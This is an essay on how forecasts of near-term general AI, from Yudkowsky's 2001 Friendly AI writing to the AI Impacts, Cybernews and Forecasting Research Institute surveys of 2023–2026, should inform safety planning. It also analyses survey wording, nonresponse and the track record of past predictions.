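# How Minority Predictions of Near-Term General AI Should Weigh in Safety Planning

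## What the question is and where it comes from

General AI, also called AGI and in older texts "true AI", is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people. Since the 1950s, some AI researchers have believed that a project already under way would produce it, while most of their colleagues have thought that no project was close. The dispute matters in practice if a badly designed general AI could do great harm, and if preventing that harm takes work that must begin before the machine exists. Funders, ministries, laboratory managers and students choosing a subject must then decide whether to begin that work, although nobody can prove to them whether the few builders who expect their own project to reach general AI are right.

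The majority view, which most researchers hold when asked, is that no current project or method is close to general AI. The minority view is that a current project or method will produce it soon. Safety work is anything people do to make the arrival of general AI less dangerous, and much of it can be done before general AI exists. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short statement from a small American non-profit called the Singularity Institute, proposed research on programs that rewrite themselves while keeping their goals. It also called for models of how AI might grow, better forecasting methods and cooperation between countries.

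The definition of general AI is imprecise, and writers on the subject have long known this. In the glossary to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined "human-equivalence" as a threshold at which an AI does work as good as a human's in some domain, or has reached general competence "in some sense", and then called the definition ambiguous and arguable. Two people can predict dates twenty years apart because one means a machine that does most office work and the other means a machine that could replace any scientist. Surveys of researchers have used definitions that differ in much the same way.

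### The setting in 2001

The majority view of 2001 followed decades of disappointment. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, had badly underestimated the difficulty of AI, and Yudkowsky and colleagues cited them in 2010 as perhaps the most infamous case. In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the field had become notorious for making grand promises and not keeping them. He attributed this reputation to people deciding too early that they understand AI, rather than to the difficulty of the problem. Making a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, he observed, but astronomers have no reputation for announcing that they will make one and then failing.

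A few projects nevertheless aimed at general AI. Cyc, led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, was an attempt to give a computer common sense by writing down everyday knowledge in a form it could reason with. Webmind, a software company, was similarly ambitious. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, said its goal was to build a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it surpassed human intelligence. It had not yet written any of this AI, but Eliezer Yudkowsky was to be its lead researcher once coding began.

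The institute was also unusual in asking what such a program would do to people. It wanted what it called "Friendly AI", which the introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defined as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Yudkowsky sent a first version of his long treatment of the idea to a mailing list on 18 April 2001. According to his announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), it took him eight months and ran to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper it grew out of. The institute formally launched the finished text in June.

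In a section on commercial projects, Yudkowsky conceded that no given commercial system was likely to threaten humanity, "certainly not as of April 2001". But he added that commercial AIs were not getting any stupider. He asked companies to design their AIs so that later versions could take on further safety features, if they seriously believed their own project had a serious chance of eventually surpassing human intelligence.

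That condition meant Yudkowsky did not need to settle whether the company's forecast was sound, because a company that believes its own forecast has a reason to act on it, whatever the rest of the field thinks. A funder or government outside the project must first work out how far to share the builder's confidence.

Yudkowsky himself shared very little of it when it came to existing machines. His chapter on policy names only one AI project, the institute's own. He was scathing about the field's claims in general, saying it was full of "hyped-up AIs" whose makers boasted of the parallel architecture of the human brain but had built something closer to an earthworm's. He pictured the best current AI projects as a row of peaks, with a line above them marking the intelligence a team would need to create AI. In 2001 that line was far above the human level, but it would sink as computing power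 grew and eventually touch the tallest peak.

In the picture, as in the majority view, every project of 2001 fell short. But the line has to meet only one peak, so the judgement that most projects are hopeless, even if correct, is little help in predicting when the best of them will succeed. Yudkowsky gave no date either. The picture has no scale because he did not know how much computing power an AI would need, and he said that nobody did.

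The book's list of frequently asked questions, which he had drawn from years of discussion on mailing lists, also has no entry on how soon any of this would matter. People had asked him how anyone could define friendliness, whether AIs would turn out selfish, and whether a program's lesser goals might overthrow its main ones. The closest question to one about timing is what happens if something goes wrong despite every precaution. He replied that trying hard to develop Friendly AI was safer than any alternative, including waiting.

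The 2001 text combines the majority's opinion of the machines of its day with a call to prepare for a machine that the majority did not expect soon. These positions are consistent if a forecast is not treated as a single date, and holding both is then not just a way of being right whatever happens.

### Why "not close" and "possibly soon" can be one person's view

A timeline is the set of probabilities a person gives to general AI arriving in each future year, or never. The median is the year by which the person thinks arrival is 50% likely. The early tail is the probability they give to much earlier years. Newspapers usually report the median, but the early tail is often more useful for planning.

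Take two invented researchers, Anna and Marek, who write down their timelines at the end of 2026.

| General AI arrives in | Anna | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 10% | 1% |
| 2032–2040 | 20% | 14% |
| 2041–2050 | 20% | 35% |
| 2051–2100 | 35% | 35% |
| after 2100, or never | 15% | 15% |

The first three rows add up to 50% in both columns, so Anna and Marek have the same median, 2050. But Anna thinks general AI has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, while Marek thinks the chance is 1%. If a journalist asked whether general AI is close, both could honestly answer no, though Marek's no would be much stronger. If a safety planner asked Anna whether it might arrive within five years, she could honestly answer yes. Those are the years a planner has to worry about first, and a survey that recorded only medians would not show the tenfold difference between the two forecasts.

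Anna's 10% may look like a concession to the enthusiasts. A little arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose that somebody has no idea which years are likelier than others and gives every year the same chance *h* of being the one in which general AI arrives, if it has not arrived already. For the median to fall at the end of 2050, 24 years away, the chance of getting through all 24 years without it must be one half:

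(1 − *h*)²⁴ = 0.5, which gives *h* ≈ 2.8% a year.

The chance that it arrives within the first five years is then 1 − (1 − *h*)⁵, or about 13%. Anna's estimate is already below that. To get down to 1%, Marek has to believe that arrival is much less likely in the next few years than later, with a chance of about 0.2% in each of them and about 5% in each year of the 2040s. His median of 2050 doesn't justify that belief by itself, but he may have good grounds for it. He might think that several discoveries are still missing and that each will take years to make and build on.

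The majority view is about projects and methods, so it doesn't settle when general AI will arrive. A researcher can be sure that nothing now running will lead to general AI and still think that an idea published next year might. Yudkowsky and colleagues took roughly this position in 2010. They wrote that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, because nobody knew how to build it. But they added that nobody could rule out unforeseen advances, and that safety strategies should allow for the possibility of AI in the medium term. The probability a person assigns to early arrival therefore includes both the chance that today's dissenters are right about their own projects and the chance that general AI arrives early by a route no one has yet proposed. A planner would have to be ready for the second possibility even if every builder now making predictions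 turned out to be wrong.

### From small projects to the largest laboratories

Ignoring the dissenters had few consequences in 2001, when their projects and the effort to make them safe were both small. Yudkowsky described himself as the Singularity Institute's only available expert on the subject. He hoped the institute could one day afford a "Friendship Evangelist" who could sign other companies' confidentiality agreements and help them with their designs. He thought it was up to the projects and their potential supporters to decide whether to prepare, because he expected regulators to enforce the wrong ideas.

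He also expected talent to matter a great deal. He was willing to trust that the smartest researchers would have the most advanced projects, and he thought cheaper computing would eventually bring AI within reach of "a lone hacker in a basement". Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, disagreed. In his *SIAI critique* (SIAI is the institute), he argued that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, never on a researcher's own desktop machine. Individuals might well have the breakthrough ideas, but they would publish them, sell them or work for hire, or a government would seize the research, as he wrote had happened with work on encryption in the 1970s.

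Hibbard came closer to the situation in 2026. The people who now say that their own projects will soon reach general AI include the heads of the largest AI laboratories, organisations of the kind he had in mind. They can spend more than anyone at Webmind or the Singularity Institute could have, which gives them some power to make their forecasts come true. They have also seen results that outsiders have not. But they have investors, customers and recruits to persuade, and predicting imminent success helps them do so. Whether theirs is still a minority view depends on which experts one counts.

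For these reasons, a judgment about the dissenters of one period does not automatically apply to those of another. Someone who dismissed the small projects of 2001 was right about them, but that reveals little about a laboratory with thousands of times the resources. Likewise, dissenters have since become rich and prominent, but this does not show that earlier ones deserved more attention than they got, or that the present ones know when general AI will arrive.

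### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument over near-term general AI mixes up three questions: how likely the minority is to be right, how much that probability matters, and what anyone should do about it now. Evidence about past forecasts and about what AI builders know bears on the first. The second depends on what is at stake and how much preparation would help. People would close a bridge that had a 5% chance of collapsing, but they wouldn't cancel a picnic over the same chance of rain. Answering the third also requires knowing what useful work exists at this stage, who could do it, and how much of it would be wasted if general AI came late.

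People who say that safety work is premature because no project is close to general AI consider only likelihood, and ignore the stakes and how long the work would take. Others conclude from the size of the stakes that the builders are probably right, but the harm an event would do is no evidence that it is coming. In 2001, Yudkowsky treated probability and stakes as separate questions. He thought the chance of danger from any existing commercial system was very low, but held that planners should weigh a scenario's stakes along with its probability. He asked companies only for some inexpensive foresight in design.

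Yudkowsky also had a historical case in which people had answered each question separately. Before the first atomic test, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Yudkowsky wrote that they "allegedly" put the chance at three in a million. They took this small chance seriously because the outcome would have been catastrophic. Their response was modest. Three of them eventually wrote a paper showing by calculation that the atmosphere could not sustain the reaction. Yudkowsky compared this with the day Lenat first switched on Eurisko, Lenat's earlier program, which could modify its own rules, including the rules by which it made the modifications. Yudkowsky thought the risk of a runaway improvement was real, though tiny. As far as he knew, nobody at the time had considered it.

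## How large the minority is and whom the surveys ask

The evidence that expecting general AI soon is a minority view usually comes from surveys of AI researchers. Reports of these surveys often merge three claims that a person can accept or reject separately: that enlarging today's systems, with more computing power and data, will be enough to produce general AI; that general AI will arrive by a given year; and that one particular organisation will build it.

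Someone who doubts today's methods can still expect general AI to arrive early by another route. Even a person fully confident in those methods can expect a long wait, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. People can also expect general AI to succeed while doubting each individual project. For example, someone who gives it a 60% chance of arriving by 2031, and thinks it will come from one of five equally likely laboratories, gives each laboratory a 12% chance and would bet against every one of them. Surveys seldom ask about particular projects, so they mostly measure opinion on methods and dates.

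### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published a survey in which 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. The question didn't specify a year, so the result doesn't show how many respondents doubted that general AI would arrive soon.

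Cybernews, an online publication, ran a smaller poll of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had written or contributed to work on AI, including papers without peer review, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the results. Cybernews defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was first trained for. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said that current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said that they were enough. Yet 22.3% said that general AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five years.

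Of the 103 participants, 68 (66%) said that general AI was "already" here or gave a date within five years, and 54 said that it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 people must therefore have given both answers.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Twenty-three respondents said that general AI exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough to make it, so at least three said it exists without saying that current methods are enough. The sample is also small. Even if Cybernews had drawn it at random, the margin of error on the 52.4% would be nearly ten percentage points either way, and online polls seldom use random samples.

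The fall from 76% in the AAAI survey to 52.4% in the Cybernews poll is poor evidence that researchers now agree with the builders about current methods. The two surveys offered different answers, which could account for much of the fall. Someone who gives scaling a 30% chance of success would have to call success "unlikely" in the first survey, but could say in the second that current methods "might" be enough. The result also depends on which kind of AI the question is about. When Cybernews asked about superintelligence, a system far better than the best human experts in many fields, the share who thought a breakthrough necessary rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

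Well-known sceptics also often criticise the method. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have both argued for years that making language models larger will not by itself produce human-level intelligence, a claim that also does not imply a particular date.

### When researchers expect general AI

The longest series of surveys on when general AI will arrive comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which questions people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. The project has run four surveys, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

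*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines "high-level machine intelligence", the subject of its main question, as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The definition is stricter than the usual sense of general AI, since a machine that matched people at nearly all intellectual work would not meet it.

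Each respondent gave three points on a timeline, for example the years by which they put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. In autumn 2023 the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% year had been 2060 in the survey a year earlier and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

By December 2024 the forecast had moved again, to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the fourth round. The expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 18 in the eight years since the first round. But AI Impacts did not publish the new figure until September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. Opinion had been changing quickly, so the answers may be a poor guide to what the same people thought by then.

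Forecasts of a date in the 2040s are not new. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey first published in a short version in 2014, reported a median estimate of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence between about 2040 and 2050, rising to nine in ten by 2075. Someone who predicted 2045 in 2014 and still predicts it in 2026 now expects to wait 19 years rather than 31.

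The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction in forecasting contests. Its definition of general AI requires a machine to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a machine exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, if it arrives by then, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

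People can easily drop the condition when they repeat the number. If general AI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is about 40%. This estimate is rough because medians across a group do not multiply exactly. The unconditional chance must then reach 50% later than 2050. AI Impacts' figure of 2042 is not conditional on general AI ever arriving, so the two surveys are further apart than the eight years between their headline dates.

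The same panel expected quick progress on narrower work. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters put the date at 2028, and members of the public at 2037. A person can therefore think highly of current systems and still expect general AI to arrive late, especially when the definition covers every non-physical occupation.

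People who work on the dangers of AI give earlier dates. In February 2026, before a summit on preventing human extinction and comparable catastrophes, 59 leading figures from that field answered a questionnaire and allowed the organisers to share their answers. The median respondent gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
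|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI papers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Same survey | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| AI Impacts, fourth round, from Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 authors of AI papers | Every task; every occupation | 50% by 2042; 50% by 2098 |
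| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 respondents | General AI by scaling up current approaches | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Year with a 50% chance of general AI | Median 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
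| Cybernews, from Playtech | October 2026 | 103 researchers | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | 22.3% say it exists; 52.4% say it needs a breakthrough |

### How the wording moves the date

The largest gap in the table is between two answers from the same survey. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% year was 2116 rather than 2047. In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, and the two questions should have had nearly the same answer.

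Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest several possible causes. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automating all of them seem harder. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or have given the year when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

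The survey produced both dates, so a writer can cite it to place general AI either within a career or beyond a lifetime. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found evidence that people had quoted the earlier date for tasks far more widely. He reanalysed the 2023 answers and merged the two questions into one curve, which reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The original curve for tasks alone reaches 20% in 2031, so his choices delay that point by 17 years.

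The delay comes partly from including the occupations and partly from how Adamczewski summarised the answers. For each year he took the median of the individual probabilities, whereas Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. A few people who give early arrival a high chance can raise a mean while hardly affecting a median. Adamczewski was moderately confident that merging the questions was an improvement, but had very little confidence that using the median was. His curve is useful mainly for showing how much such decisions matter, and it would be a mistake to treat 2073 as the corrected answer.

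The form of the question affects the answers even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years. They gave the other half fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. Both forms are meant to produce the same curve, but the 50% point for tasks was 2040 (17 years ahead) when respondents supplied years and 2057 (34 years ahead) when they supplied probabilities. Grace and colleagues could not tell which form was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the 2047 date reported in headlines.

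The movement between rounds can still be real, because a survey with an unreliable scale can detect a change as long as its questions stay the same. AI Impacts asked both forms of the question in 2022 and 2023, and even the longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

Some answers also depend less on a question's wording than others. In 2023 AI Impacts asked four versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Grace, defending the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, explained that three versions had a median answer of 5% and the fourth 10%. That twofold difference is much smaller than the gap between 2047 and 2116.

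A forecast of what other experts will say can be misread as a forecast of what will happen. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to an outcome in 2030. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most resembled its scenario of "rapid" progress. After a critic objected, the institute changed its report to match the question, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Someone who felt certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would have answered 23%. The institute's 2026 question about general AI also depends on the panel's agreement, so a panellist has to forecast both the technology and whether her colleagues will acknowledge it.

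### Who receives the questions and who replies

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues the year before. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was about 15%. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, a reader objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also raised the possibility of a bias towards alarm.

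Both objections concern danger more than dates, but nonresponse could distort the dates too. Suppose that 20% of the people who reply expect general AI within ten years, but only 10% of those who don't reply do. With a response rate of 10%, the true share among everyone invited would be 11%, little more than half of what the survey found. The survey would instead understate the share if the people who expect general AI soonest were too busy building AI to answer.

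Korzekwa and his co-authors looked for such a bias and reported, in the journal version of the 2023 paper, that most groups had responded at similar rates. This makes a badly lopsided sample less likely. But they could compare groups only by what is known about the people who didn't respond, which doesn't include their timelines.

The choice of whom to invite may matter more. The 2024 round probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, as Portfolio noted, because these companies now publish less at the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts took its names. The results therefore give too little weight to the people who have worked most closely with unreleased systems. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic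 about their field, since optimists are more likely to enter it.

Even among researchers who publish at the same conferences, forecasts differ by background. In the 2023 survey, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know why. If a conference attracted more of these researchers one year, the average forecast could become earlier without anyone changing their mind.

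Self-selection is strongest among the 59 safety leaders. Many people choose to work on the risks of general AI because they think it might come soon, and someone who expects it in 2100 has less reason to. The leaders' median of 2033 shows what this community believes, which is useful to anyone who funds it or hires from it. It can't be combined with the researchers' surveys as if the summit's respondents were another sample from the same field.

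### The laboratories and their critics

The heads of the laboratories announce their predictions publicly, so no survey is needed to learn them. At the end of 2025 Wladawsky-Berger reported that industry leaders at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI expected general AI between 2026 and 2029, well before the expert panel did. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that his company's new model, Astra, might mark the beginning of the era of general AI, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article. His hint is about the present rather than the future, and anyone assessing it would need to know what he means by general AI as well as what Astra can do.

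In November the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was proceeding roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to help from the company's own models. Anthropic withheld the most important data, so outsiders could not check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the work but said it was hard to know by exactly how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

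Some people who do not run AI laboratories now predict dates as early as those who do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the main author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said that autumn that he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning a rapid run of progress in which AI systems improve their successors. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones treated the shortest of these predictions as outliers even in the AI safety community, where most people still put the extreme dangers a few years away. Still, it is no longer very accurate to describe the builders as predicting success and outsiders as doubting it.

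LeCun and these people disagree about more than one thing, though reporters often present him as the opponent of them all. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) presents him as believing that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the greatest danger. These are views about risk, and someone could accept or reject them whether they expect general AI in 2028 or 2080. Contrasting LeCun with Kokotajlo doesn't show how many researchers agree with either of them about the date.

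### Whether "minority" still fits

Confidence in current methods still seems to be a minority position among researchers. About a fifth of the Cybernews sample said without reservation that current methods were enough, and at most 24% of the AAAI respondents thought scaling was any better than unlikely to succeed. Neither survey is good enough to show whether the share has grown.

The raw answers that Adamczewski published allow a rough count of near-term predictions in 2023. Among respondents who gave probabilities for the task question, at least 15% put the chance of success within ten years at 50% or more. Among those who gave years, at least 15% expected the chance to reach 50% within seven years. So at least one in seven of the AI researchers who answered this question already held something like the near-term view, three years before the alarm of 2026. Among respondents who gave probabilities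 for the question about occupations, at most 15% put the chance within ten years above 10%.

By October 2026, two thirds of the Cybernews respondents said that general AI existed or would exist within five years. If their sample were random, they would still be a majority after allowing for the margin of error. But Cybernews asked about a much easier target than AI Impacts did. A system can match a well-trained person at "a wide range" of tasks and still fail at thousands of others, so someone could truthfully tell Cybernews that general AI exists and tell AI Impacts that machines won't do every task until 2042. Among the 59 safety leaders, even odds by 2033 is the middle of the range. The heads of the largest laboratories usually expect a near date, so a sceptic among them would be in the minority.

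Researchers may not realise how divided they are. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would do every task. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". Among those who named a year by which they thought the chance was 50%, the middle 70% of answers ranged from seven to fifty years ahead, so many people at both ends must have thought their own view was fairly ordinary.

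The probability that the majority gives to the early years is more useful for safety planning. On the question about tasks, the median respondent who supplied years gave a 10% chance within five years, while the median respondent who supplied probabilities gave 10% within ten. On the question about occupations, the median probability for ten years was zero. A planner who wanted to adopt the median researcher's estimate for the early years would therefore find three different estimates in one survey.

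The published curves can blur these early years further. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and so cannot always pass through a respondent's three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit was poor, the largest error was at the 10% or 90% point, never at the 50% point. Using more flexible curves made little difference to the average across all respondents, but it changed the beliefs about early arrival attributed to some individuals.

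The average also does not describe a typical opinion. Adamczewski found that on the question about occupations, respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. With tasks and occupations combined, a quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

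## How past predictions and past denials have fared

A planner choosing between Anna's timeline and Marek's may want to know which kind of forecaster has done better before. Some AI researchers have promised general AI over the past seventy years, and none have produced it. That familiar history leaves out how many researchers made such promises and how the doubters' own predictions turned out.

### The first promises

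The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference gave no date for general AI, though critics often treat it as the first broken promise. Its four signatories wanted ten people to spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could solve, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over the summer.

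Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count the Dartmouth proposal as wildly inaccurate, but they think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. Its signatories included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the first mass-produced general-purpose computer. They had spent years turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and intelligence looked like another such problem.

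Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would "be the world's chess champion" within ten years. That took forty years. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of these quotations to their originals for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant general AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. This supports the doubt less than it seems to, because comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are better at everything, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still leave him the typing. Simon's technical claim was about all work, and it failed in 1980.

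Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1961, aged 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, before any machine had done so. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He probably never made his most quoted prediction, which *Life* magazine reported in 1970, that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. His denial is easy to believe, because the reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor as ready to explore the moon.

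The mathematician I. J. Good made several forecasts, which show how his estimate changed over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date moved fifteen years later between 1959 and 1970, and each forecast put the machine roughly two decades away.

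### How general the optimism was

Simon, Minsky and Good are easy to quote because they wrote their expectations down. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications on AI don't discuss when general AI would come, and he suspects that doubters had less reason to raise the subject. Shannon did raise it in 1963. He thought the danger of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future" and might never arise.

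At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's general picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce admitted he was no expert on computers but said he was "not at all converted". Minsky offered to bet on what a computer of the day might eventually read, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

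Muehlhauser tried to work out which side he would have taken. He guessed that with fewer than 15 hours of reading, and mostly optimists to talk to, he might well have shared their enthusiasm. With more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have mostly agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He acknowledged that he was writing with hindsight, but his estimate suggests that a diligent funder in the 1960s could have found good reasons for doubt.

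The earliest survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. The minority who expected it within 20 years were wrong, and so were those in the middle group, since general AI had not arrived by 2022. In total, 59% of the sample was too optimistic, including many who did not think general AI was close.

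The supposed seventy years of promises also include a long gap. Muehlhauser dates the peak of optimism to 1956–1973. After that, few experts discussed general AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier embarrassment. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. Researchers who later looked for published predictions of general AI found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. Senior researchers popularised the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where they used it to warn their colleagues against exaggeration.

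### Dates from the small projects

Yudkowsky gave no date in his 2001 book, but he had named several elsewhere. In a September 1999 mailing-list reply, he put success at 2020 if other people ran the work, and said he would like to have it done by 2005. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target of 2010, "with 2005 being preferable", for creating an intelligence smarter than any human. He described the plan as "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it". When he announced it on 1 January 2000, he also made the date conditional: "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

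A target that depends on starting soon is hard to judge, since its author can always say that the work began late or the money never came. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, attributes to him a plainer guess from 2001, that his project's AI would reach the critical stage between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". If the quotation is accurate, he was wrong about the whole range. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* also includes his 1996 calculation, based on trends in computer hardware, that a runaway acceleration of technology would come in 2021.

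Ben Goertzel, who had led Webmind, attached a similar condition to his hopes in the title of his 2014 essay collection, *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. The ten years have passed, but nobody can say whether the condition was met. He has since named 2029 as the earliest likely year, according to IFLScience's *Top computer scientist thinks super intelligent AI could be here by 2029*.

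### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

Famous quotations are a poor sample of past predictions, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had found in the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when AI would reach the human level.

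Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a person gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If they predicted only a partial AI, or a superintelligent one, he used their date unchanged. The method requires considerable judgement. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later revision of the collection, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as dates fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

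The resulting dates differed by as much as fifty years, even among predictions made at about the same time. Armstrong and his colleagues later reported a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding dates beyond 2100. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. One cynical explanation is that forecasters choose about twenty years because it is soon enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that a wrong prediction won't hurt their careers. Good's dates show that a sincere forecaster could produce the same pattern by making a fresh estimate every few years and finding the problem no smaller.

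Armstrong and Sotala also tested the cynical theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death, which gives the theory little support.

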